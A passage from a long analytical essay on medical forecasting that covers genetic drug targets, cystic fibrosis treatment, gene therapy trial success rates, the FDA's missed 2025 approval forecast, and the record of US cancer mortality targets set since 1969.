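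Small genetic effects hinder the search for drugs much less. One of Collins's slides lists as a misconception the idea that a gene with a modest effect on risk must be a poor drug target. Common variants in the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that helps make cholesterol, change cholesterol levels only slightly, but statins, which block the enzyme, lower them a great deal. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs with genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without it. If a drug without such evidence has a 10% chance of success, a drug with it has about a 26% chance and will still probably fail.

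Many genes also code for proteins that are hard to target with drugs. A small molecule usually needs a pocket in the protein to bind to, and antibodies mostly can't get inside cells. AI programs can now predict the shapes of most proteins, which helps chemists look for pockets, but some proteins don't have one. A review of genetics in reproductive medicine, *The future for genetic studies in reproduction*, reports an analysis of 991 genes that association studies had linked to diseases and other traits. Small molecules could plausibly act on 21% of them, and antibodies or other proteins on 47%.

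The 2001 draft genome paper cited a prediction that the number of drug targets would exceed several thousand, according to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* (Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) counted 433 new human targets among drugs approved since 2000. Only 17% of them had support from genetic association studies and similar sources. Until about 2015, this evidence tended to appear after the drug was approved, so genetics more often confirmed targets than identified them.

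*Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* gives a much higher figure, finding genetic support for about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022. That figure covers all approved drugs, including new drugs against old targets, and the genetic evidence may have come after the drug, so it is compatible with a slow start in turning genetic findings into treatments.

A treatment must also reach the right tissue at the right time. A barrier keeps most large molecules out of the brain, and by the time a patient has symptoms, many nerve cells may already be dead. *Disease stages and therapeutic hypotheses in two decades of neurodegenerative disease clinical trials* (Mortberg, Vallabh and Minikel, 2022) covers 3,238 trials in Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and similar diseases. Of these trials, 89% required participants to have a diagnosis already, and only 2.7% admitted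 people without symptoms. Yet the genes behind the new drugs often affect whether the disease starts, and may have little influence on how it progresses.

PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, shows how quickly a genetic discovery can lead to a drug without these obstacles. Regulators approved the first drugs based on it in 2015, 12 years after researchers linked the gene to disease. *Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D* calls that gap "amazingly short". The PCSK9 protein circulates in the blood, where an injected antibody can bind to it, and an ordinary cholesterol test soon shows whether the drug is working.

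### Cystic fibrosis

Cystic fibrosis should have been one of the easier diseases to treat, because faults in a single gene, CFTR, cause it. Collins and his collaborators found the gene and its most common fault in 1989, after a search that Collins estimated had cost $50 million. The gene codes for a channel that lets chloride out of cells. Without a working channel, thick mucus clogs the lungs and infections slowly destroy them.

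Many researchers thought a treatment was close, and the obvious approach was to give patients a working copy of the gene. Within a year two teams had corrected the defect in lab-grown cells, and by 1993 doctors were trying gene therapy in patients. But mucus and the immune system kept most of the new genes out of the cells, and any benefit wore off. A British trial published in 2015 gave patients monthly inhaled doses for a year, and their lung function ended up less than four percentage points better than that of patients on a placebo.

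The treatment that worked came from ordinary drug chemistry. Around 2000 a patients' charity, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, began paying a company to test many chemicals on cells with the faulty channel. One screen of about 228,000 compounds led to ivacaftor, which helps the channel open. The FDA approved it in 2012, but at first only for a mutation that about 4% of patients have. With the common mutation, F508del, the protein folds wrongly and the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the surface, so ivacaftor alone has little to act on. In 2015, combining ivacaftor with a second drug that helps the protein fold improved lung function by only about three percentage points.

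In October 2019 the FDA approved Trikafta, which adds a third drug. It improved lung function by about 14 percentage points over a placebo in its main trial. About 90% of patients have at least one copy of F508del, a mutation the drug can treat, although the first approval covered only those aged 12 or over. Patients must keep taking the pills, and the drug does nothing for people whose mutations leave them with no protein to repair. It went on sale in the United States at more than $300,000 a year. Guo, Garratt and Hill estimated in 2022 that only 12% of people with cystic fibrosis worldwide were receiving it.

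The first drug aimed at the cause therefore took 23 years from the discovery of the gene, and a drug for most patients took 30. A forecaster in 1989 who expected the treatment to be gene therapy was wrong about the method as well as the date. Even if the faster gene-hunting that Collins praised in 2000 had found the gene in two weeks, it would have shortened the whole effort by only a quarter, because the search took about ten years and the work after it took thirty.

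### How long translation takes

Many writers on medical research put the translation lag, the time from a discovery to its use in patients, at 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on this lag and found that hardly any two measured the same thing. Three estimates happened to include the number 17. Balas and Bohen reached it by adding up averages from studies of separate steps between original research and use in practice. One of those steps had a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues started from recent papers on five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the citations back through four generations of research, which took between 13 and 21 years. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to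 its sale, and 17 years was the top of the range.

The 24-year figure comes from a 2008 paper by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes at length. They chose 32 treatments, each with a claimed benefit in a paper published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. For each treatment, they measured the time from the first description or patent of the substance to the first highly cited paper claiming a benefit. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases fell between 14 and 44 years.

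This lag begins earlier than a forecaster would start counting, because chemists may describe a substance long before anyone thinks of the use in question. Vitamin E had been known for decades when researchers claimed that it prevented heart disease. Later studies contradicted that claim, and long lags were typical of such treatments. The median was 44 years for treatments whose claimed benefits later shrank or vanished, and about 17 for the rest. The lag also ends at a highly cited paper, which may appear well before or after doctors adopt the treatment. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) adds that the citation threshold left out important successes, including bone marrow transplants and the antibodies used against cancer.

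Neither figure starts with the discovery of a gene, but Mortberg and colleagues measured from that point for brain diseases. They found 16 new drug ideas with genetic support, and the first trial began an average of 13 years after the genetic finding. Adding IQVIA's median of ten years for clinical development gives 23 years, the same as the wait from the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene to ivacaftor. The match is partly luck, since Morris and colleagues warn against this kind of addition. The total also leaves out every gene that has yet to lead to a trial.

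## Gene therapy and the odds of passing every trial stage

In principle, gene therapy is the most direct way to get from a known gene to a treatment. Doctors give the patient a working copy of the faulty gene, so chemists don't have to find a drug that fits the protein. The copy usually travels in a vector, a virus altered to deliver the gene without causing disease. Doctors either put the vector into the patient's body or use it to change some of the patient's cells in a laboratory and then return them. In cystic fibrosis, the vectors never reached enough cells. Gene therapy did work for some other diseases, but much later than its pioneers expected.

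### From the first trial to a custom edit

On 14 September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the first approved American trial of gene therapy. Their patient was a four-year-old girl, Ashanthi DeSilva, whose body lacked ADA, an enzyme that immune cells need to survive. They took some of her white blood cells, added a working ADA gene and put the cells back. She did well, but she also kept taking the enzyme as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

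By 1995 reviewers had approved more than 100 trial plans. An expert panel commissioned by NIH and led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky concluded that no trial had clearly shown a benefit, and criticised researchers and their sponsors for overselling results. W. French Anderson, a leader of the 1990 trial, still predicted in *Nature* in 1998 that gene therapy would almost certainly revolutionise medicine over the next 25 years. By 2023 American doctors could use it to treat about ten rare inherited diseases and several cancers. This was real progress, but most doctors had never used it, so Anderson's forecast was wrong in any ordinary sense of "revolutionise".

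The first disaster came a year after his article. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and used pills and a strict diet to control a mild form of a liver disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a large dose of a modified cold virus carrying the gene he lacked. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction. The FDA found that the team had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers.

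The first clear success followed within months, and it also went wrong. In April 2000 a Paris team reported that it had given working immune systems to infants with a severe inherited immune deficiency. A London team had similar results. Of the 20 boys the two teams treated, five later developed leukaemia, and one of them died. The vector had inserted the new gene near genes that drive cell growth and switched them on. The first case came to light in 2002, more than two years after treatment, so a forecaster who judged the Paris trial at the end of 2001 would have called it an almost complete success.

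European regulators approved their first gene therapy, Glybera, in November 2012, for a rare disorder of fat in the blood. Its maker charged about €1 million for it, sold it for only one patient and let the licence lapse in 2017. In 2016, the regulators approved a gene therapy for ADA deficiency, the disease treated in the 1990 trial.

The United States took longer to approve its first gene therapy. The FDA's product list of September 2012, *Vaccines, Blood & Biologics*, includes cord blood and cultured skin and cartilage cells but no gene therapy. Most accounts, including *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025), date the first American approval to 2017, when the FDA approved Kymriah, which adds a gene to a patient's immune cells so that they attack leukaemia. The date moves to 2015 if Imlygic, a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanomas and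 that the FDA approved that year, counts as a gene therapy. The agency's current list of gene therapies includes Imlygic, but a slide from FDA (2021) that names seven approved gene therapies leaves it out.

Gene editing, which changes a patient's DNA at a chosen place, moved faster. Scientists described the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. Britain approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, in November 2023, and the FDA followed on 8 December. Casgevy's developers edit blood stem cells outside the body, so they could build on years of earlier gene therapy work with the same cells. In July 2026, the FDA extended the approval to children aged two and over (FDA, 2026).

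In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ Muldoon, a baby with a deadly metabolic disorder, with a gene edit designed for his own mutation. Scientists made the treatment in a few months, and early results suggested that it was safe and working, according to BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy*. Hardly anyone in 1990 would have forecast a drug made for one child that quickly. But the results came from one patient with a short follow-up, and a treatment designed for one person cannot go through the usual three phases of trials.

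### Following 100 candidates

Most treatments do have to pass those phases, and many fail. Attrition is the loss of candidates at each stage of testing. The likelihood of approval is the probability that a treatment entering its first human trial eventually wins approval, and it is the product of the pass rates at every stage:

Likelihood of approval = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the chances of passing each trial phase, and *p*₄ is the chance that the regulator then approves the treatment. Each chance applies only to treatments that passed the previous stage, so multiplying them is correct even if results at different stages are correlated.

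NEWDIGS, a research group at Tufts Medical Center, estimated trial success rates for orphan (rare-disease) gene therapies. Its *Durable Cell and Gene Therapy Comparative Success Rates* (2023) compares them with figures from BIO, the biotechnology trade association, for all drugs.

| Stage | Orphan gene therapies: pass rate | Left of 100 | All drugs: pass rate | Left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
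| Phase 1 | 77% | 77 | 52% | 52 |
| Phase 2 | 48% | 37 | 29% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | 75% | 28 | 58% | 9 |
| Regulatory review | 100% | 28 | 91% | 8 |

Gene therapies pass each stage at a rate of 48% or higher, yet 72 of the 100 candidates fail. A forecaster who looks only at the next stage will overestimate the chance of approval. An ordinary drug entering phase 1 has a 52% chance of passing that phase but only an 8% chance of being approved. At the start of phase 2 the two figures are 29% and 15%, and at the start of phase 3 they are 58% and 53%. The overestimate is largest at the start of phase 1, which is also when a discovery tends to make the news. Averaging the ordinary drug's four pass rates gives 58%, an even larger overestimate at that point.

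If the true approval rate for new drugs is 8%, a forecaster who gives every drug a 52% chance can expect a Brier score of about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A forecaster who always says 8% can expect about 0.07.

Some reforms would do little to improve the odds of approval. If the regulator approved every drug that passed phase 3, the likelihood of approval would rise only from 8% to just under 9%. If every drug passed phase 1, it would rise to about 15%. Phase 2 removes a larger share of the candidates that reach it than any other stage does.

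A forecast that some treatment for a disease will win approval is much more likely to be right than a forecast that one particular candidate will. If failures were independent, three gene therapies with a 28% chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one approval. With an 8% chance each, it would take nine drugs to raise that chance above 50%. But candidates for the same disease often share a weakness, as the early *ras* inhibitors did, so they tend to fail together.

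The gap between 28% and 8% overstates the advantage of gene therapies. NEWDIGS also used IQVIA's figures, which put the likelihood of approval for all drugs at 13%. BIO reports the same figure for drugs in similar disease areas. Compared with either baseline, orphan gene therapies are about twice as likely to be approved, not three and a half times as likely. An advantage of that size is plausible because these therapies mostly treat diseases with a single known genetic cause, and genetic evidence improves the odds for ordinary drugs too.

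The 100% success rate at regulatory review deserves more suspicion, because few gene therapies had reached that stage by 2023. Success rates are also accurate only if developers report their failures. McCarthy (2026), in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, reports that a leading Chinese medical university is investigating the death of a child in an experimental trial.

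Treatments like Kymriah reprogram a patient's immune cells. For blood cancers, NEWDIGS put these treatments' pass rates at 40% in phase 1, 43% in phase 2 and 100% at both later stages, or 17% overall. They did worse than other blood cancer drugs in phase 1 and better afterwards, so a low pass rate in phase 1 doesn't mean that the treatments that pass are likely to fail later.

### The FDA's forecast for 2025

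In January 2019, the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and the head of its centre for biological products, Peter Marks, predicted that by 2025 the agency "will be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapy products a year" (reported in BioProcess International). They based this on the treatments then in trials and on past success rates, an approach close to the outside view that Flyvbjerg recommends.

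They did not say what would count as a product. A fair rule is to count every product on *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*, a list kept by the FDA office that reviews them. Each product counts once, in the year of its first licence, and new uses don't count. The following totals come from matching that list with FDA's approval records, chiefly *2023 Biological License Application Approvals*, *CBER 2024 Orphan Approvals (new BLAs)* and *2025 Biological License Application Approvals*.

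| Year | Products | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Casgevy, Elevidys, Lantidra, Lyfgenia, Omisirge, Roctavian, Vyjuvek | 7 |
| 2024 | Amtagvi, Aucatzyl, Beqvez, Kebilidi, Lenmeldy, Regenecyte, Ryoncil, Symvess, Tecelra | 9 |
| 2025 | Encelto, Itvisma, Papzimeos, Waskyra, Zevaskyn | 5 |

The forecast failed, as the FDA approved five products in 2025, half the predicted minimum of ten. A stricter count would be four, excluding Itvisma because it contains the same gene therapy as Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy approved in 2019. The agency approved at least six more products between January and mid-September 2026, the latest being Fayuvi, which FDA (2026) announced on 17 September. The pace is faster than in 2025, but the total is still short of ten.

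Published counts of 2024 approvals differ because people include different products. The FDA's list of orphan approvals has seven and omits Regenecyte, a cord-blood product for transplants, and Symvess, a laboratory-grown blood vessel with its living cells removed. Marden and Cho (2025), in *Cell & Gene Therapies*, counted eight new products, seven of them for rare diseases. BiopharmIQ counted nine, including Regenecyte. The FDA's *2024 Biological License Application Approvals* further complicates the count because it lists a second licence for Casgevy, granted in January 2024 for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia.

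Counting that licence separately would bring the 2024 total to ten, just inside the forecast range. The FDA's *CY 2024 Report from the Director* says the agency had approved ten new cell and gene therapies for rare diseases since August 2023. The lists show only nine such products, so the report may have counted Casgevy twice. Marden and Cho also found at least six new uses for existing products in 2024, and including those would put that year's total well inside the range. In February 2025 they thought the FDA was on course to meet its forecast. A resolution criterion written in 2019 would have settled which approvals count, but the forecast for 2025 itself fails under any reasonable criterion.

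Timing is one likely reason the forecast missed, since a success rate alone doesn't show when approvals will come. Gottlieb and Marks expected more than 200 applications a year to begin human trials from 2020. Ten to twenty approvals would be 5 to 10% of 200, which is reasonable given an overall success rate of 8%. But clinical development takes a median of about ten years, so most of the successful treatments among those applications would arrive around 2030, not 2025. There is no evidence that the FDA calculated its range this way, and many such applications come from university researchers who never intend to sell a product.

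Refusals also lowered the number of approvals in 2025. Hoffman (2025), in *Top FDA Gene and Cell Therapy News*, describes two. The FDA turned down tab-cel, a cell therapy for a cancer that can follow transplants, over problems at a factory, and deramiocel, for heart disease in boys with muscular dystrophy, because it wanted more evidence that the treatment worked. In July 2025 it also refused the treatments it later approved as Fayuvi and Tudriqev. If it had approved all four that year, the count would have been nine. A treatment approved at the second attempt counts as a success in a table of success rates, even if the delay made it miss a forecast's deadline.

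### Projections of the pipeline

NEWDIGS and its collaborators have been making longer projections since 2019. They take the treatments in trials, apply a pass rate and a duration to each phase, and estimate how many patients will use each treatment. They count only durable therapies, which doctors give once. Their later projections count product-indications instead of products. A product-indication is one product matched with one disease and one target, so a therapy that treats three diseases counts three times.

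*Estimating the Clinical Pipeline of Cell and Gene Therapies* (Quinn, Young and colleagues, 2019) projected that doctors would have used 30 to 60 products to treat about 350,000 Americans by 2030. The FDA's forecast, made the same year, was much higher. Its low end, ten approvals a year, implied 60 products between 2025 and 2030 alone. The paper's narrower definition explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

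*Updated projection of US durable cell and gene therapies product-indication approvals* (Norman, 2020) summarised the July 2020 revision, which projected tenfold growth "but with large uncertainties". A later version used data up to December 2023, when 21 products had 34 approved product-indications. NEWDIGS's *Cell and Gene therapy (CGT) pipeline deep dive* projects 85 by 2033, with a range of 75 to 96. That is about five new product-indications a year, half the FDA's lowest figure, even though this measure can count one product several times.

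The group changed both the unit and the end date of its forecasts, so it is hard to say whether it has become more cautious. Its forecast of 30 to 60 products for 2030 is on track, since adding later one-time therapies to the 21 products of 2023 already gives roughly 34. Its patient forecast looks much too high. Zolgensma, one of the most widely used gene therapies for an inherited disease, had reached only several thousand patients worldwide by 2025.

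NEWDIGS's *Approved cell and gene therapy (CGT) products* also named types of treatment that might be available by 2026. It listed more therapies for blood cancers and for rare diseases of the blood, eyes and nervous system, and all of these arrived. It also listed treatments for two common conditions, knee arthritis and a form of macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in old age. Neither condition had an approved product on the FDA's list at the end of August 2026.

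### After approval

In April 2024 the FDA licensed Beqvez, a gene therapy for the inherited bleeding disorder haemophilia B, and Pfizer priced it at $3.5 million. Pfizer dropped it ten months later, and Hoffman reports that no patient had received it since approval. Beqvez still counts as a success in every table of approvals, and it was still on the FDA's product list in August 2026.

A gene therapy can work and still find few users, as in haemophilia. Patients already have drugs that prevent most bleeds, so a one-time therapy has to be better than a routine they can tolerate. Many patients who receive it also need steroids to control the immune reaction. BioMarin withdrew Roctavian, its gene therapy for haemophilia A, after slow sales, according to BioPharma Dive. NEWDIGS calls uptake the main uncertainty in its model and assumes a therapy could take from one to seven years to reach peak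 use. It expects faster uptake where a disease is severe and patients have no good alternative.

Price is an obstacle even for therapies that patients want. MMIT's *Drug Approvals* gives list prices of $2.2 million for Casgevy and $3.1 million for Lyfgenia, a rival sickle cell therapy. Even at such prices, a developer may lose money when a disease affects very few people. The US government has tried to help by granting vouchers, which a company can use to get a faster review of another drug or sell for about $100 million. Marden and Cho quote Marks as saying that without a voucher, a gene therapy for 20 or 30 people is "completely non-viable". *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval* (Jensen, 2026) notes that the maker of Genglycos, a therapy for a rare sugar storage disease, received a voucher when the FDA approved the therapy in August 2026. Bluebird bio, the maker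 of Lyfgenia, won approval for three gene therapies but still had to sell itself in 2025 for a small fraction of its peak value.

Approval also doesn't settle how long a treatment will work or what harm may appear later. Hilberg and colleagues cite evidence that gene therapy for haemophilia works for at least several years, though its effects are hard to predict. Lyfgenia carries the FDA's strongest warning because of the risk of blood cancer, and patients need lifelong monitoring. In November 2026, Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in patients who had received Zolgensma (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). These reports don't prove that the therapy caused the tumours. The FDA recommends 15 years of follow-up after gene therapy, and even children treated with Zolgensma in the year it was approved have completed less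 than half of that.

Even an approved gene therapy can have doubtful benefits. The FDA approved Elevidys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2023 although it had missed the main goal of its trial, according to BioSpace's *6 Recently Approved Cell & Gene Therapies*. Two patients died after treatment, and in 2025 the agency and the manufacturer clashed over the therapy's future. A forecast of an approved gene therapy for Duchenne by 2025 would have been correct, even though the treatment was not the cure families had hoped for.

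### Expectations that survive disappointment

Hilberg and colleagues looked in six British and American newspapers for signs that three decades of delays had made people more careful. They searched coverage from January 2020 to April 2023 for "gene therapy", found 447 articles, and kept 176 after removing duplicates and irrelevant pieces. Two of the researchers read the whole set twice and compared it with the hopes that politicians and scientists voiced at the White House in June 2000.

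The coverage was consistently positive, and critical voices were "remarkably hard to find". Journalists discussed price and access but paid much less attention to uncertain long-term effects and failing companies. Studies of other technologies, such as fuel cells, had described a cycle in which excitement gives way to disappointment and then to more sober expectations. Hilberg and colleagues found no sober phase for gene therapy and suggest that a second wave of excitement followed the first.

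The study's criticism of the newspapers may be a little harsh. Regulators approved several effective gene therapies during the years it covers, so some of the optimism was justified. The sample starts in 2020, so it excludes the coverage that followed Gelsinger's death and the leukaemias. No one can score a positive article as a forecast, either. The study is good evidence that past failures received little attention, but weaker evidence that readers expected too much.

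Experts can be just as hopeful. Hilberg and colleagues cite a review of the opinions of 1,430 rare-disease researchers, who expected genetic therapies to be the standard treatment for rare genetic diseases before 2036. There are thousands of such diseases, while NEWDIGS projects 85 product-indications by 2033, many of them for cancers. The gap is still very large if "genetic therapies" includes RNA drugs, of which the FDA has approved nearly two dozen. Faster approval of custom treatments like KJ Muldoon's could narrow it. In October 2026 the FDA proposed a framework for approving therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). That would help people whose mutations are too rare for their own trial, but developers would still have to work through those thousands of diseases one at a time.

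## Targets, funding and publicity as sources of early dates

The rare-disease researchers who expected genetic therapies to be standard before 2036 were presumably giving their honest opinion, but many well-known medical dates began as targets. An institution picks a year to attract money or effort, and people then repeat it as if it were a forecast. The public can end up with a date that is far too early even though nobody miscalculated. American cancer policy is a good example, because campaigners and officials have named a series of dates since 1969 that can be checked against death certificates.

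### Cancer by the bicentennial

In December 1969 the philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies, who wanted more money for research, paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. They suggested conquering the disease by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, and quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who believed that a cure was very close and that only will, money and planning were missing.

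Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later. It gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI) more money and let it send its budget request straight to the president, but it set no date for a cure. The 1976 date came from the campaign for the law. By 1975 the officials running the programme were writing of the "ultimate conquest of cancer", a phrase that gives no year, in an update reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*.

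The cancer death rate did not fall in time for the bicentennial. CDC's *Death rates for malignant neoplasms, by sex, race, Hispanic origin, and age* reports that the rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, rose from 198.6 deaths per 100,000 people in 1970 to 207.9 in 1980.

### Half the deaths by 2000

In the mid-1980s NCI adopted its own target, to cut cancer mortality by 50% by 2000, but the target had two versions. The staff report excerpted in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* in July 1985 defined it as 50% below the rate NCI then projected for 2000. NCI's director, DeVita, described it in *The Next Fifteen Years* as half the 1980 level. The director's version was harder to meet because the projection allowed for rising lung cancer.

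The number was based on DeVita's estimates that halving the smoking rate by 1990 would lower the death rate by 15%, fuller screening by 3%, wider use of the best existing treatments by 10 to 15%, and new treatments by another 10%. These add up to 38 to 43%, leaving 7 to 12% for changes in diet. The staff report assumed steady progress in treatment and no major breakthroughs.

It relied on people changing their habits. Adult smoking was supposed to fall from about 34% to 15% or less by 2000, and obesity from 20% to 5%. In 2000 about 23% of adults still smoked, and obesity had risen to around 30%.

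The target also depended on money. The Cancer Letter reported that NCI would need about $2 billion a year by 1990 to have a realistic chance of meeting it, and that Congress was about to argue over the budget. NCI received about $1.6 billion in 1990, so the condition was not met, but a budget one-fifth short is a poor explanation for a miss this large. The death rate in 2000 was 199.6, only 4% below the 1980 level. NCI also missed the easier version of the target, which was to halve the projected rate. For 199.6 to be half of that rate, NCI would have to have projected nearly double the 1980 rate.

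### No deaths by 2015

In February 2003 a later NCI director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced a goal of eliminating "suffering and death" from cancer by 2015. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) reports that he announced it without warning, in the middle of a talk to NCI's advisory board.

In *2015*, an interview that NCI published (Miller, 2003), he said that some cancers would disappear and that patients would live with the others, as people live with diabetes, but he did not promise a cure. He argued that knowledge was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth 64 cents after a week and more than $5 million after 30 days. He thought cancer research was past its second week. As evidence, he cited the number of papers scientists had published on cancer, which rose from about 130,000 by 1971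 to almost 1.5 million by 2003.

Those figures imply that the number of papers doubles about every nine years, so by 2015 there would be roughly two and a half times as many. More importantly, the elevenfold growth in papers had no visible connection to how many patients died, since the death rate in 2000 was almost exactly what it had been in 1970.

Von Eschenbach's examples had mixed results. In The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), he suggested that a type of CT scan might be a major step towards catching lung cancer early, and in 2011 a large trial found that such scans cut lung cancer deaths by 20%. He also mentioned trials of vitamin E and selenium against prostate cancer. Neither prevented it, and vitamin E turned out to raise the risk. He called a blood-protein test for ovarian cancer tremendously exciting, but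 other laboratories could not reproduce it.

In 2015 nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer, a rate of 158.5 per 100,000. Von Eschenbach sometimes spoke only of eliminating "premature death", but that goal was not met either. Among people aged 55 to 64, the cancer death rate fell by only 23% between 2000 and 2015.

The same interviewers asked him why he had to name a year, since nobody disputed the rest of what he said. His two predecessors had refused to make predictions. He answered that the institute had to set a timeline and drive towards it. In other words, he chose the date for its effect on people's behaviour.

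Two years later a senator asked how much money it would take to reach the goal by 2010 instead. In *Director's Update*, von Eschenbach (2005) replied that an extra $4.2 billion over five years "could accelerate progress", although the goal might not be fully achievable by then. This would have increased NCI's budget by about a sixth. He was treating the date as something Congress could partly buy, and his agency would receive the money.

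The Cancer Letter's *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (2003) reports that the American Association for Cancer Research, a professional society, endorsed the goal at a meeting that NCI had supported with $2 million. The society faced unpaid bills of $5 million to $6 million after cancelling an earlier meeting because of the SARS outbreak. A scientist at the meeting who thought the date absurd had little to gain from saying so. However, the society may well have endorsed the goal without NCI's money, because its statement also asked for more spending on basic research, which its members do.

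### A smaller target and a real decline

The American Cancer Society, a charity, had set a more modest goal in 1996, when its board challenged the country to halve the 1990 cancer death rate by 2015. American Cancer Society (2016) reviewed the outcome and put the fall at 26%, based on trends up to 2014. The final rates, 216.0 for 1990 and 158.5 for 2015, give a fall of just under 27%, a little over half the target.

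The decline varied widely between cancers. Death rates fell by 53% for prostate cancer, 47% for colorectal cancer in men and 39% for breast cancer in women. Lung cancer death rates fell by 45% among men but only 8% among women, many of whom had taken up smoking later. Death rates for all the less common cancers combined fell by 13% in men and 17% in women. The goal was roughly right for cancers that doctors could already prevent, detect early or treat, and much too high for the others.

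The rate has continued to decline, from 141.8 in 2023 to 139.4 in 2024 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, 2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) estimates that the fall since 1991, largely due to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, had averted 4.8 million deaths by 2023. The number of deaths is still rising slowly as the population grows and ages. Provisional data for 2025 show 622,832 deaths, about 3,000 more than the year before (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, *Mortality in the United States*, 2026).

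There are new targets too. American Cancer Society (2019) aims for a rate 40% lower in 2035 than in 2015.

| Target | Rate required | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| NCI: half the 1980 level by 2000 | 104 | 199.6 |
| NCI: no deaths from cancer by 2015 | 0 | 158.5 |
| American Cancer Society: half the 1990 level by 2015 | 108 | 158.5 |
| American Cancer Society: 40% below the 2015 level by 2035 | 95 | 139.4 in 2024 |

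NCI's target for 2000 has still not been met 25 years later, although the cancer death rate has fallen by a third since 1980. The goal for 2035 is also behind schedule. After nine of its twenty years the rate is down 12%, and at that pace it would fall about 25% by 2035. In 2022 the White House set another goal, described in *Shifting the Cancer Screening Paradigm*, of cutting cancer mortality by at least half over 25 years. That requires an average fall of 2.7% a year, but the fall in 2024 was 1.7%.

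### AIDS and Alzheimer's disease

Heckler missed her two-year date for testing an AIDS vaccine, but the date was still useful. Critics were accusing the government of neglecting the epidemic, and she answered them in the same 1984 speech. She left office in December 1985, four months before the two years ended. DeVita and von Eschenbach also left their posts well before their target years of 2000 and 2015. An official who names a distant year benefits immediately and rarely has to explain the outcome.

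In May 1997, President Clinton committed the United States to developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years and compared the effort to Kennedy's moon landing. There was still no vaccine in 2007, but Clinton had said there were no guarantees, which marks the date as a target rather than a forecast.

The first goal of the US government's 2012 national plan for Alzheimer's disease was to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease by 2025. A 2014 law required the National Institutes of Health to state every year how much money it would need to meet the plan's goals, an arrangement modelled on NCI's. Annual spending on research into Alzheimer's and related dementias grew from about $450 million in 2011 to more than $3.5 billion by 2023.

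The prevention half of the goal failed, since no drug was approved to prevent Alzheimer's at the end of 2025. Whether the treatment half succeeded depends on what counts as treating the disease "effectively". In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, an antibody that clears the protein amyloid from the brain. In its main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale. The FDA approved a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024. Both can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and neither stops the disease. A generous judge could call this effective treatment, but most families would not. Xu and colleagues record 116,022 deaths from Alzheimer's in 2024, about 2,000 more than in 2023, although the age-adjusted rate fell slightly.

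### Whose estimate reaches the public

Early dates can also emerge when everybody is sincere. Suppose 20 research groups estimate how long a treatment will take, the true answer is 20 years, and their estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of five years. The estimates are unbiased as a group, but the shortest of the 20 will, on average, be a little under 11 years. If a reporter or a funder listens to the group with the shortest estimate, the public hears "about ten years".

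This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some forecasts are more likely than others to be made, published or remembered. It probably begins before anyone makes a forecast. A biologist who thinks stem cells will take fifty years to help patients has a good reason to work on something else, so a reporter who calls stem cell laboratories will mostly reach optimists. Predicted dates also get more attention than refusals to predict. The two NCI directors who declined to predict anything set no deadline that others could later report as missed.

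The Cancer Letter describes a press conference at the society's 2003 meeting where some speakers were more hopeful than others. The leukaemia specialist Thomas Look had "no doubt" that targeted drugs would completely change the outlook for leukaemia patients by 2015. Michael Stratton, who led a British project on cancer genomes, said that scientists had hundreds of mutations but not hundreds of targets, and still had to find out which ones mattered. Look's forecast came true for some chronic leukaemias but largely failed for the most common acute form in adults. Stratton gave no date, and his remark would have made a less interesting headline than Look's.

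### Stem cells in the news

Stem cells, which can turn into other kinds of cell, attracted bold claims for a further reason. The research first depended on human embryos, and many people opposed it on moral grounds, so its supporters had to show that the benefits would be large. Bubela, Li and colleagues argue in *Is belief larger than fact* (2012) that this fight and governments' hopes for jobs and new industries inflated expectations.

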